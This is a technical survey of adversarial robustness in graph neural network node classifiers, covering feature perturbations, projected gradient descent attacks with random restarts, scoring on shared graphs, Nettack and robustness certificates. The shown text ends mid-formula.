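# Adversarial robustness of graph neural networks to perturbed node features

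## What a feature attack on a graph node classifier can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers linked by citations, accounts linked by friendships, or proteins linked by interactions. It computes each node's output from the features of that node and the nodes linked to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, fraud detection and drug discovery. A very common task is node classification, in which the model uses a graph and the labels of a few nodes to predict labels for the rest.

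A prediction is adversarially robust if it stays the same under every small change to the model's input within a stated limit. Researchers first studied this property on separate inputs such as images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) extended this work to graphs whose nodes carry features, where altering one node can affect the predictions for others. Much of the later work deals with edges, and according to *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), most proposed defences address changes to the graph's structure, while advances against feature attacks have been limited.

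Social platforms often have malicious attackers, but Günnemann points out in *Graph Neural Networks* that the worst case matters even without an attacker. Gene interaction networks, for example, often contain spurious edges introduced during their construction, and a scientist who relies on the predictions needs to know how much harm such errors could do.

### The graph convolutional network

In a social network of N accounts, a node classifier might label each account as genuine or spam. The network's adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per account, with a 1 where two accounts are friends and a 0 elsewhere. Its feature matrix X has one row per account and one column for each of D features, such as the account's age or its number of posts per day.

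The usual test subject in this literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Each of its layers computes

H′ = σ(Â H W)

H holds one vector per node as the layer's input, and H′ holds the new vectors. For the first layer, H = X. W is a matrix of trainable weights shared by all nodes. The function σ acts on each entry separately and is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Â is a normalised version of the adjacency matrix. Normalising adds a link from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own information, and then divides the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of links of node i, including the self-link. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which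 a neighbour with few links gets more weight than one with many. In Kipf and Welling's two-layer model, the last layer uses a softmax instead of the ReLU to turn each node's scores into class probabilities.

Other GNNs differ mainly in the weighted sum. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which samples a fixed number of neighbours at random, aggregates their vectors (by a mean or a maximum, for instance) and joins the result to the node's own vector before applying the weights. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Those weights depend on the features, so an altered feature vector can change a neighbour's weight as well as what it contributes.

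### A misclassified node whose own features are intact

Each GCN layer passes information along one edge, so in a network with L layers, a node's prediction depends on every node up to L edges away and no others. These nodes are its receptive field.

In a chain of three accounts, Ana is friends with Ben and Ben is friends with Cleo, but Ana and Cleo have no link. Counting self-links, Ana and Cleo have two links each and Ben has three. The Ana–Ben and Ben–Cleo entries of Â are both 1/√6, about 0.41. The Ana–Cleo entry is zero, so in a one-layer network, changing Cleo's features cannot affect Ana's prediction. A second layer multiplies by Â again, and the Ana–Cleo entry of Â² is 1/√6 × 1/√6 = 1/6, so Cleo's features can now affect Ana's prediction.

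Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, give the general rule. Write ΔX for the change to the feature matrix, and drop the ReLU for simplicity. The scores before the softmax then change by exactly

Â^L ΔX W

where W now stands for the product of all the layers' weight matrices. Suppose the model scores Ana as genuine by a margin of 0.10 over spam, and that an edit to Cleo's profile, once multiplied by W, is worth 0.90 in favour of spam. One sixth of it, 0.15, arrives at Ana. Her margin falls to −0.05 and the model labels her as spam, although nobody has touched her account or her list of friends. The same edit shifts Ben's margin by about 0.31. With the ReLU back in place these figures are only approximate, because the function can block part of a change.

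Zügner and colleagues noted that a prediction based on several nodes might be steadier than one based on a single node, but that one manipulated node might also set off a cascade. In the chain, averaging dampens a direct attack, since only 5/12 of a change to Ana's own features survives in her two-layer score. But it also lets an attacker change her score by altering the features of people she has never met.

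The receptive field also limits the attacker. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) searches for harmful edge changes only within the receptive field of the nodes under attack, because a change anywhere else wastes the budget.

### The attacker's options

A feature perturbation replaces the node feature matrix X with X + ΔX and leaves the edges unchanged, while a structure perturbation adds or removes edges and leaves X unchanged. Sources disagree on which is easier for a real attacker. Günnemann suggests that changing node attributes may be relatively easy and injecting edges harder. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) takes the opposite view for bank fraud, where a criminal can simulate transactions (edges) but can hardly alter a customer's age. The answer seems to depend on the feature. For example, a spammer can easily rewrite a profile text but cannot change the registration date the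 platform recorded. A threat model that lets the attacker change every column of X therefore gives the attacker more power than many real attackers have.

What an attack changes also depends on when it happens. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the data after the model is trained, so the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before training, so the model learns different weights. Poisoning is harder to compute because properly judging a candidate change means retraining the model on the changed graph.

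Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate, grey-box attacker who has the training data and labels, trains a "surrogate" model on them, and attacks that model instead. Günnemann prefers the white-box case for claims about robustness. This preference is sensible because a model that withstands every perturbation a fully informed attacker could choose also withstands those of a less informed attacker, but the reverse is not true.

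A local attack tries to change the prediction for a single node, so the attacker can design a separate perturbation for each target. A global attack has to make many predictions wrong with one perturbed graph. Local attacks therefore have higher success rates, but these rates do not measure the drop in accuracy over the whole graph.

Finally, the attacker may or may not control the target. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the "attacker nodes", the only nodes the attacker can manipulate. They call an attack direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not among the attacker nodes. In their example of an influencer attack, a fraudster hijacks some accounts and edits them to change the label of another account outside his control, as with Cleo and Ana in the chain.

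### How much the attacker may change

Any classifier fails if an attacker can change features without limit. That failure is appropriate, because an account whose every feature has changed is in effect a different account. The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change, and its form depends on the features.

When node features are binary, the attacker's budget limits how many can be flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, written ‖ΔX‖₀ ≤ Γ. In the citation graph Cora, a standard benchmark with 2,708 papers, each paper has 1,433 binary features that record which words it contains. Zügner and colleagues counted flipped features and changed edges together. They doubted that limiting this count was enough to keep a change inconspicuous, so they also preserved properties such as which features occur together.

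For continuous features, the budget limits the size of the change. It can cap the change to each value, |ΔXᵢⱼ| ≤ ε, or it can cap the Euclidean length of the change, either for one node's row or for the whole matrix. Mafi and colleagues cap the length for the whole matrix, called the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in ΔX. Each binary flip adds 1 to that sum, so Γ flips have a Frobenius norm of √Γ.

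A limit of 0.01 on the change to each feature value is much looser than a limit of 0.01 on the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation. In a matrix of Cora's size, with about 3.9 million entries, the per-value limit allows a Frobenius norm of up to 19.7, almost two thousand times the other limit. Attacks reported with the same 0.01 limit in two papers can therefore differ greatly in strength.

What an attacker can change also depends on whether each node has its own limit or the whole graph shares one. A shared budget of 100 flips lets the attacker make one flip on each of 100 accounts, or all 100 on a single account. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with edges. On Cora-ML, another citation graph, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes. The average node has only 5.68 links, so an attacker could replace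 entire neighbourhoods several times over. Gosch and colleagues therefore impose a limit per node alongside the global one, and the same precaution makes sense for features.

### Training on the worst case

Let B be the set of perturbations that the budget allows. A white-box evasion attack searches B for the ΔX that most increases the model's loss ℓ, the error measure that training reduces. Mafi and colleagues call the exact solution intractable when the attack flips features and the network uses ReLUs. Attackers approximate it, commonly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step to raise the loss and moves the result back inside the budget.

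Adversarial training builds this search into the training of the model:

min over θ [ max over ΔX ∈ B of ℓ(f(A, X + ΔX; θ), y) ]

Here f is the GNN, θ its weights and y the known labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the search for weights that keep the loss low under that attack. In practice, each training step attacks the current model, computes the loss on the perturbed features and adjusts the weights. The next step needs a new perturbation because the weights have changed. An attack of k gradient steps multiplies the compute for each training step by about k.

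Random changes would take less computation, but they are a poor substitute. Günnemann reports that randomly dropping edges during training does little for adversarial robustness, possibly because random samples do not represent the worst case well. This concern also applies, to a lesser degree, to every practical attack, because the formula takes the maximum over B, while the model trains only on the perturbations that one particular search finds.

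### Known graphs and new ones

In transductive learning, the test nodes are in the graph during training, with their features and links but without their labels. Kipf and Welling trained this way on Cora, using the feature vectors of all 2,708 papers and the labels of 140, 20 per class. In inductive learning, the test nodes are absent from training. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, classified Reddit posts that were not in the training data, and proteins in entirely new interaction graphs.

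Gosch and colleagues prove that a trivial defence is perfect against evasion attacks in the transductive setting. The model stores the clean graph during training and, at test time, uses that copy in place of whatever graph arrives. The attacker's changes then have no effect, and clean accuracy stays the same. But such a model has learned nothing about resisting perturbations, and it is useless once the graph really changes, for example when a new account is added. The defence fails in the inductive setting because there is no stored copy of the new nodes. Zügner and colleagues gave a simpler reason in 2018 why evasion is a poor fit for transductive learning. The model trains on the same graph it has to label, so an attacker who alters that graph also alters the training data, which makes poisoning the more natural threat.

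### Two meanings of transfer

Researchers use "transfer" in two senses. A perturbation transfers when an attacker computes it against one model and it also causes errors in another. Zügner and colleagues found that perturbations made for a simplified GCN also harmed other graph models, which is why attacks through a surrogate can work. Researchers also say that a defence transfers when a model that resists one attack resists a different one. This second kind of transfer is far less certain, and it matters more to anyone who wants to rely on a defence. Günnemann warns that a GNN "might only perform well for one type of attack but not another".

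Accuracy under attack is the share of nodes that the model still classifies correctly after one particular perturbation. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest share that any perturbation in B could produce. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can only lower that bound. Akhondzadeh and colleagues lowered it for edge perturbations with an evolutionary search that reduced accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. Results from earlier attacks had made the same models look more robust than they were. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a given prediction.

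The consequence is worse when comparing two models. Suppose that under some attack an ordinary GCN keeps 40% accuracy and an adversarially trained one keeps 70%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the 30-point difference between them does not bound the true gain in either direction. A stronger attack might leave the models at 35% and 38%, which would show that nearly all of the apparent gain came from the weakness of the first attack.

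If the first attack came close to the maximum possible damage, no other attack with the same budget can do much more, and the 70% will hold. Even then, the result covers only that budget. A model that withstands small shifts in every feature value may still fail when an attacker concentrates the change on one account. How far to trust any reported gain therefore depends on how close the search came to the worst case within its budget and whether the next attacker will keep to that budget.

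## Projected gradient descent on node features and its random starting points

How much of the possible damage an attack finds depends on how it searches the perturbations its budget allows. For continuous features, the usual search method is PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017. It works almost unchanged on graphs because a GNN's loss can be differentiated with respect to the feature matrix X, just as an image classifier's can with respect to the pixels. The main difference is that all the nodes in a graph may share a single perturbation, which affects how to choose the loss and score repeated runs.

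### The algorithm

The attacker holds the edges A and the trained weights θ fixed and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a loss and a starting perturbation, either zero or a random point inside the budget.
2. Run the GNN on X + ΔX and compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to X.
3. Add a step of length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, replace it with the nearest point inside.
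5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) condenses steps 2 to 4 into one update that works for any norm. In the notation used here it is

ΔX ← Π( ΔX + α μ(G) )

where μ turns the gradient into the steepest direction of unit length and Π is the projection back into the budget.

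For the linear GCN of the previous section, whose scores are Â^L X W, the gradient is

G = Â^L E Wᵀ

Each row of E is the derivative of the loss with respect to one node's scores. With cross-entropy, this is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Rows for nodes the attacker is not targeting are zero. Multiplying by Â^L passes each node's row back along the edges to every node in its receptive field, so one backward pass gives the attacker a direction for changing the features of every account in the graph. An attacker targeting only Ana also gets a gradient for Cleo's features, scaled by the weight of 1/6 between the two accounts.

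### Choosing the loss

Attacks commonly use cross-entropy as their loss because models train on it. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The alternative is a loss based on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies a node when its margin is negative. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses a margin loss for attacks on single nodes, because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a stronger attack.

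When one perturbation has to fool many nodes, cross-entropy has the further weakness of pushing hardest on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for edge attacks in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. With two classes, cross-entropy pushes down a node's margin with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. A node that the model already gets wrong, with p = 0.05, receives a push of 0.95, about twice the 0.45 received by a node that it barely gets right, with p = 0.55.

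The Carlini–Wagner loss, a margin loss that ignores nodes once they are misclassified, avoids this problem but gives all other nodes equal weight. In the worst case, the attack uses its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without flipping any. Geisler and colleagues instead apply the hyperbolic tangent to the margin, so that nodes far from the decision boundary on either side receive little weight. The two nodes above then receive weights of 0.01 and 0.96. Their new losses can double the strength of an attack. Leaving misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy helped a greedy attack a great deal but hardly helped PGD. They suspect that nodes drift back across the boundary once the loss ignores them.

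The same problem arises with features if the nodes share a Frobenius budget. A per-value limit removes the shared budget, but misclassifying different nodes can still require opposite changes to the same feature value. For example, an attack may have to raise an account's post count to get one neighbour misclassified and lower it to get another misclassified. The loss function determines which neighbour the attack favours.

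### Steps, projections and stopping

Under a per-value limit |ΔXᵢⱼ| ≤ ε, the steepest direction is the sign of each gradient entry. Each step moves every value up or down by α, and the projection then clips each entry of ΔX to the range from −ε to ε. Under a Euclidean limit on the whole matrix, the direction is G/‖G‖_F, and the projection multiplies ΔX by ε/‖ΔX‖_F if ‖ΔX‖_F exceeds ε. Under a Euclidean limit per node, the attacker normalizes each row of G and rescales each row of ΔX separately. If the features have a natural range, such as 0 to 1, the attacker also clips X + ΔX to that range.

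One rule sets the step size to α = 2ε/T for T steps, and Mafi and colleagues use it with T = 40. The steps add up to 2ε, the diameter of the budget, so a run can cross from one side to the other. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) note that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to the step size, and they draw it at random.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. An attacker with a single target can stop as soon as the target's label changes. Since the loss can fall from one step to the next, Geisler and colleagues return the perturbation with the highest loss, which may not be the last one. To check whether a run was long enough, an evaluator can lengthen it and see if accuracy still drops. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that an image classifier's accuracy drops only marginally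 when the attack is lengthened from 100 to 1,000 steps. Such a result means that the run has converged, though possibly to a perturbation far from the worst case.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is PGD with a single step of size ε from the clean features:

ΔX = ε · sign(G)

The fast gradient method (FGM), the Euclidean counterpart of FGSM, uses ΔX = ε · G/‖G‖_F. Repeating FGSM with small steps and clipping gives the "basic iterative method". According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), Madry and colleagues consider this method essentially PGD. Their version adds the random start.

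### A target and one neighbour

Suppose that a target account t has one neighbour u and that each has two features. The model averages the two feature vectors and multiplies by a weight vector, so the target's margin is

m = ½(x_t + x_u) · w, with w = (1, −2)

Let x_t = (0.6, 0.2) and x_u = (0.5, 0.1). The margin is 0.25, and the model classifies the target correctly. The attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.1.

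The gradient of the margin with respect to either account's features is ½w = (0.5, −1), so the attacker should lower the first feature and raise the second. If the attacker can change only the target, its features become (0.5, 0.3). The margin falls by ½(0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.15, to 0.10, and the prediction stays correct. If the attacker also changes the neighbour's features to (0.4, 0.2), the margin falls by another 0.15, to −0.05, and the model misclassifies the target. This node would have appeared robust in an evaluation that perturbed only the target.

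The gradient is the same everywhere, so FGSM reaches this answer in one step. PGD with α = 0.025 takes four steps to get there, and clipping undoes any further movement.

With a Frobenius limit of 0.1 on the whole perturbation, the attack fails. The gradient for both accounts together has norm ½√10, about 1.58, so FGM lowers the margin by only 0.16, to 0.09. A Frobenius limit of 0.2 is a fairer counterpart to the per-value limit, because four changes of 0.1 each have a norm of 0.2. The margin then falls to −0.07, slightly below the −0.05 of the per-value attack, because the attacker can put more of the change into the second feature, which has twice the weight.

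### Binary features

A paper in Cora either contains a word or does not, so a gradient step that adds 0.03 of a word has no meaning. Attackers deal with this by relaxing the problem. They allow fractional flips during the search and round at the end. Let S be a matrix of the same size as X with entries between 0 and 1, and let the perturbed features be

X + (1 − 2X) ∘ S

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The factor 1 − 2X is +1 where a word is absent and −1 where it is present, so an entry of 1 in S flips the feature completely. A budget of Γ flips becomes a limit of Γ on the sum of S. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, developed this scheme for edges, and the formula above is the same construction applied to X.

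The projection first clips every entry of S to the range from 0 to 1. If the sum still exceeds Γ, it subtracts the same number μ from all entries and clips again, choosing μ so that the entries sum to Γ. Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. For example, if three candidate flips have values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the budget is one flip, μ is about 0.27 and the projected values are about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03.

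To round these values, the attacker treats them as probabilities, draws several sets of whole flips, discards those over budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, 23% of draws contain more than one flip and 24% contain none, so a single draw would often be useless. Xu and colleagues use 20 draws, and Mujkanovic and colleagues use 100. Mafi and colleagues round deterministically by scoring every possible flip with their continuous solution and taking the Γ highest-scoring ones that the data allow.

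Rounding the perturbed features to binary values can undo much of the attack's damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues count this "relaxation gap" among the biggest drawbacks of PGD on discrete data. Accuracy under attack on a graph with binary features should therefore be measured with the rounded perturbation. An unrounded perturbation has a lower margin, but it can assign a fractional value to a word that a document must either contain or not contain.

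### Different attacks under one name

Xu and colleagues, whom papers on GNN robustness often cite for "PGD", attack a graph's edges and leave its node features unchanged. Their attack searches over all N(N−1)/2 possible edges and limits how many change. With a budget of 5% of the edges, it raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0% using a cross-entropy loss and to 27.8% using a Carlini–Wagner loss. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the Carlini–Wagner loss was more effective, giving an error rate of 37.1% against 36.0% for cross-entropy. These figures are not evidence of how altered features would affect the same GCN.

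Mafi and colleagues cite the same paper for a 40-step attack on features, though their settings (a Euclidean limit, normalised steps and five restarts) follow Madry. Mujkanovic and colleagues found a different ambiguity in papers that propose defences. In some, the researchers say only that they used PGD, which most likely means they computed a perturbation on an ordinary GCN and then applied it to their own model. That is a much weaker test than running PGD on the defence itself.

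Two PGD results are comparable only if both papers state which matrix the attack changes, the form and size of the budget, the loss, the steps, the starting point, the number of restarts and the model that supplied the gradients. Without these details, an apparent gain in robustness may be due to a change in the attack.

### When the starting point matters

In the example with two accounts, the margin is linear in ΔX, so every starting point leads to the same result and a random start adds nothing. The starting point can matter when one perturbation targets many nodes, even if the network is linear. The summed cross-entropy is then a convex function of ΔX, which can have several separate local maxima on the boundary of the budget, and the one PGD reaches depends on where it starts.

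Sometimes the clean features are the worst possible place to begin. The objective from which Mafi and colleagues derive their own feature attack is ‖Â^L ΔX W‖², the squared size of the change in the scores. It is zero when ΔX is zero and can never be negative, so the clean input is its minimum. If the norm is the Frobenius norm, the gradient is

2 Â^{2L} ΔX W Wᵀ

which is also zero at ΔX = 0. PGD from the clean features would take no step at all, and a careless evaluator would record perfect robustness. Almost any random start avoids this. The same trap exists for every smooth objective that measures the distance between the perturbed output and the clean one. Cross-entropy against the true label normally has a non-zero gradient at the clean input and does not share the problem, although Mujkanovic and colleagues report that starting from zero can also cause trouble in edge attacks.

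ReLUs create flat regions of another kind. While its input is negative, a ReLU is inactive and no gradient passes through it. Suppose a node's margin depends on a single feature change δ through such a unit:

m(δ) = 1 − 20 · max(0, δ − 0.05), with |δ| ≤ 0.2

At δ = 0 the unit is inactive, the margin is 1 and the slope is zero. FGSM therefore fails, and so does PGD from the clean input, however many steps it takes. Yet δ = 0.2 would bring the margin down to −2. PGD can reach this point from any start above 0.05, because the slope there is −20. A uniform random start between −0.2 and 0.2 lands above 0.05 with probability 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. With five independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.625⁵, about 0.905.

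If an evaluator attacked 100 nodes of this kind separately, they would measure 100% accuracy using PGD from the clean input, about 62% using one random start per node, and about 10% using five. The true worst-case accuracy is zero in all three cases.

Random restarts usually help less than the one-feature example suggests. Suppose an inactive unit sums 1,433 features, as many as Cora has, with equal weights. Random changes to the features mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is only about 1.5% of the maximum shift, which an attacker produces by moving every feature in the same direction. If the unit needs a quarter of that maximum to become active, as in the example, a random start would have to land about 16 standard deviations from the average, which no realistic number of restarts will achieve. In practice, PGD can still make progress because other units are usually active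 and supply a gradient, even when the random start fails to activate this one.

### How starts are drawn, and what restarts have found

Under a per-value limit, the attacker draws each entry of ΔX uniformly between −ε and ε. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes Madry's method this way. Under a Euclidean limit, a uniformly random start uses almost the entire budget in an arbitrary direction, because nearly all the volume of a ball with millions of dimensions lies close to its surface. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) starts closer to the original input, with a perturbation half the size of the best one found so far.

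*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) recommends restarts because nonlinear activations make the loss non-convex, so a search can get stuck in a local optimum. Evidence from images suggests that extra steps do not replace extra starts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% under an attack with 100 steps and no restarts. An outside evaluator reduced it to 52.9% with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. That evaluator tested only 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the extra drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

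Restarts do not always change a comparison between models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two kinds of attention. Three random starts per image made the attacks more successful, but the same kind of attention still looked more vulnerable.

Relying on a single run is riskier when comparing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples*, restarts help attackers especially against models trained for robustness. If the same is true of GNNs, a single run will overestimate accuracy under attack more for the adversarially trained model than for the ordinary one, and part of the measured gain from adversarial training will disappear when the attacker uses restarts.

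### Scoring restarts on a shared graph

Restarts are simple to score on images. Each image has its own perturbation, so an attacker can use run 1 for one image and run 4 for another. The evaluator counts the attack on an image as successful if any run makes the model misclassify it.

The same rule is wrong for a global attack on a graph. Suppose a model classifies ten nodes correctly, and an attacker runs PGD twice. The first perturbation causes errors on nodes 1 and 2, and the second on nodes 3 and 4, so each leaves an accuracy of 80%. Counting every node that failed in either run would give 60%. But the attacker must submit a single feature matrix, so the correct figure is 80%, the lowest accuracy of any single run. Mujkanovic and colleagues score their global attacks this way, taking the strongest complete perturbation at each budget.

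The error grows with the number of restarts. If five runs each fooled the model on an independent 20% of nodes, the mixed score would be 0.8⁵, or 33%, although no run brought accuracy below 80%. The mixed score may also be lower than the accuracy under any allowed perturbation, so it is no longer an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and could make a sound defence look broken.

When each target is attacked separately, the evaluator may keep the worst run for each target, as with images, because each target has its own ΔX and its own fresh copy of the graph. This measures how many nodes an attacker could fool one at a time, but it takes far more computation than a global attack. With 40 steps and five restarts, a global attack needs 200 passes through the network, while separate attacks on 1,000 nodes need 200,000, though each of these passes only has to cover the target's receptive field.

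An evaluator can sometimes construct a single feature matrix that achieves a mixed score. If the receptive fields of nodes 1 and 2 do not overlap with those of nodes 3 and 4, and the limit applies to each value or each node, the evaluator can combine the changes around nodes 1 and 2 from run 1 with those around nodes 3 and 4 from run 2. The combined matrix stays within the limit and causes all four errors. Under a total budget, the combined changes may exceed the limit. In either case, the evaluator has to run the model on the combined features and recount the errors.

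Models with random predictions have a related scoring problem. The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* can reject an input, and over enough runs it will probably reject even a clean image at least once. Counting any failure over many runs would attribute this noise to the attack, so the paper estimates the probability of a correct prediction instead.

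### PGD inside the training loop

Adversarial training runs an attack before every weight update. With k PGD steps, each update needs k + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. With R restarts it needs Rk + 1, which is why Chiang and colleagues look for ways to strengthen PGD without restarts.

Robust training may also need more updates. Xu and colleagues, training against edge changes, used 20 attack steps per update and 1,000 updates, compared with 200 updates for ordinary training. That comes to about 21,000 passes instead of 200. They also doubled the number of hidden units from 16 to 32. Robust training lowered the error rate under an attack on 5% of Cora's edges from 28.0% to 22.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. But the gain nearly disappeared when the same attack method could change 10% of the edges, with error rates of 32.1% for the model trained against 5% changes and 32.7%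 for the ordinary model.

"Free" adversarial training saves time by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the perturbation and the weights. Ordinary PGD training discards the weight gradients from the passes that update the perturbation. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, apply this idea to node features in FLAG, whose description *ResearchCodeAgent* (2025) reproduces. They designed FLAG to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, so its success is not in itself evidence of robustness.

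Transductive training adds a limitation specific to graphs. The loss covers only the labelled nodes, such as 140 of Cora's 2,708 papers, so the rows of E for all other nodes are zero. In a two-layer GCN, the gradient therefore reaches only papers within two links of a labelled one. For the rest, the gradient gives PGD no direction in which to change the features, so the model never trains on worst-case changes to them. An attacker at test time targets the test papers and may well alter those same features.

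### Problems that restarts do not solve

Random restarts can't correct a poorly chosen loss, because every run optimizes the same one. With cross-entropy and a budget shared across nodes, 50 runs may all use the budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Their agreement would look like convergence, even though a single run with a better loss could do more damage.

Restarts also fail against many forms of gradient masking, where a model hides the gradient that an attacker needs but remains easy to fool. For example, if a defence rounds every feature to one decimal place before the GNN sees it, the output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every starting point. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness* takes steady accuracy under restarts as a sign that its model does not mask gradients, but this is weak evidence because the rounding defence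 could pass the same test. A better check is to change the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues replace the component that masks gradients with a smooth substitute while they compute gradients, then test the resulting perturbation on the original defence. For models with random components, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* recommends averaging over the randomness when computing the gradient.

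Finally, restarts search only within the attack budget. PGD on X cannot add an edge, and a search that may change each value by at most 0.1 cannot completely rewrite one account. If the attacker in the two-account example could alter only the target, the margin would stay at 0.10 after any number of restarts, but editing the neighbour as well would lower it to −0.05.

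## Flipped word features in citation graphs: guarantees and robust training

In a citation graph with binary features, the smallest change an attacker can make is to flip one feature, which adds a word to a paper or removes one. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, an attack that searches for such flips together with edge changes. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) then took on the opposite problem of proving that no allowed set of flips can change a paper's predicted label.

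### How Nettack chooses a word

Nettack works on a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, whose scores are Â²XW. Let t be the target paper, "old" its current class and c the strongest rival class. Adding word i to paper u changes the rival's lead by exactly

[Â²]ₜᵤ (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,old)

and removing the word changes it by the same amount in the other direction. Suppose the word "bayesian" has a weight of 1.4 for the class "probabilistic models" and 0.2 for "neural networks". In the three-node chain used earlier, adding this word to the paper at one end moves that paper's own scores by 5/12 × 1.2 = 0.5 towards "probabilistic models". Adding it to the paper at the other end moves them by only 1/6 × 1.2 = 0.2.

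Because the surrogate is linear, flipping one feature does not change the effect of flipping another. For a fixed rival class, the best set of ten flips is therefore the ten with the highest scores. Edges are harder to score, since a new edge also changes the normalisation of its endpoints. Zügner and colleagues found that the gradient for an edge is often a poor estimate of the effect of changing it and sometimes has the wrong sign, so Nettack computes that effect exactly. At each step it makes the single best feature flip or edge change, until the budget runs out.

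Nettack also rejects words that would look out of place. It builds a second graph that links two words if they occur together in at least one paper. A random walker starts at a randomly chosen word from the paper's original words and takes one step along a link. Nettack may add a word only if the walker reaches it with more than half the highest possible probability. It may always remove words, because removal creates no new combinations.

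For example, suppose a paper contains "inference", which occurs with 10 other words, and "method", which occurs with 40. A candidate linked to both would have a probability of ½(1/10 + 1/40) = 0.0625, so the threshold is 0.031. A candidate linked only to "inference" has a probability of 0.05 and passes, while one linked only to "method" has a probability of 0.0125 and fails. The test therefore favours words that occur with the paper's more specific vocabulary.

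The test affects which words Nettack changes most often in papers on neural networks. With the test, these words include "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they include "david", which occurs in no paper in that class.

### Words compared with edges

Edge changes raised the surrogate's loss more than feature changes did. Combining the two worked best, with only about three changes needed to cause a misclassification. One likely reason edge changes have more effect is that a new edge brings in all the words of another paper, while a flip alters one word. Nettack's budget still counts both kinds of change equally.

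Nettack's best-known results come from changing links and word features together. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 papers in each of five runs on Cora-ML, allowing two more changes than the target had links, and retrained the GCN on each altered graph. The share of targets classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% when Nettack could alter the target itself, and to 67% when it could alter only five of the target's neighbours. They reported no separate success rate for word flips on the retrained GCN, so these figures give little indication of how vulnerable the GCN is to changed features alone. Researchers were still using Nettack in 2026, in benchmark rankings and as a comparison for newer feature attacks.

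### A bound on every allowed set of flips

When Nettack fails to change a label, a better attack might still succeed. Zügner and Günnemann avoid this problem by bounding the damage that any allowed perturbation can do to a trained GCN. The attacker may flip at most q words in any one paper and at most Q words in total. Only flips in the target's receptive field need to count toward Q.

In the experiments, q is 1% of the number of features, or about 29 words per paper on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed, a larger citation graph. Most of the results use Q = 12. At that value, the limit per paper matters only on PubMed, because on the other two graphs the attacker can make all 12 flips in one paper.

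For each rival class y, the quantity of interest is the worst margin

m(y) = min over allowed X′ of [ score of the predicted class − score of y ]

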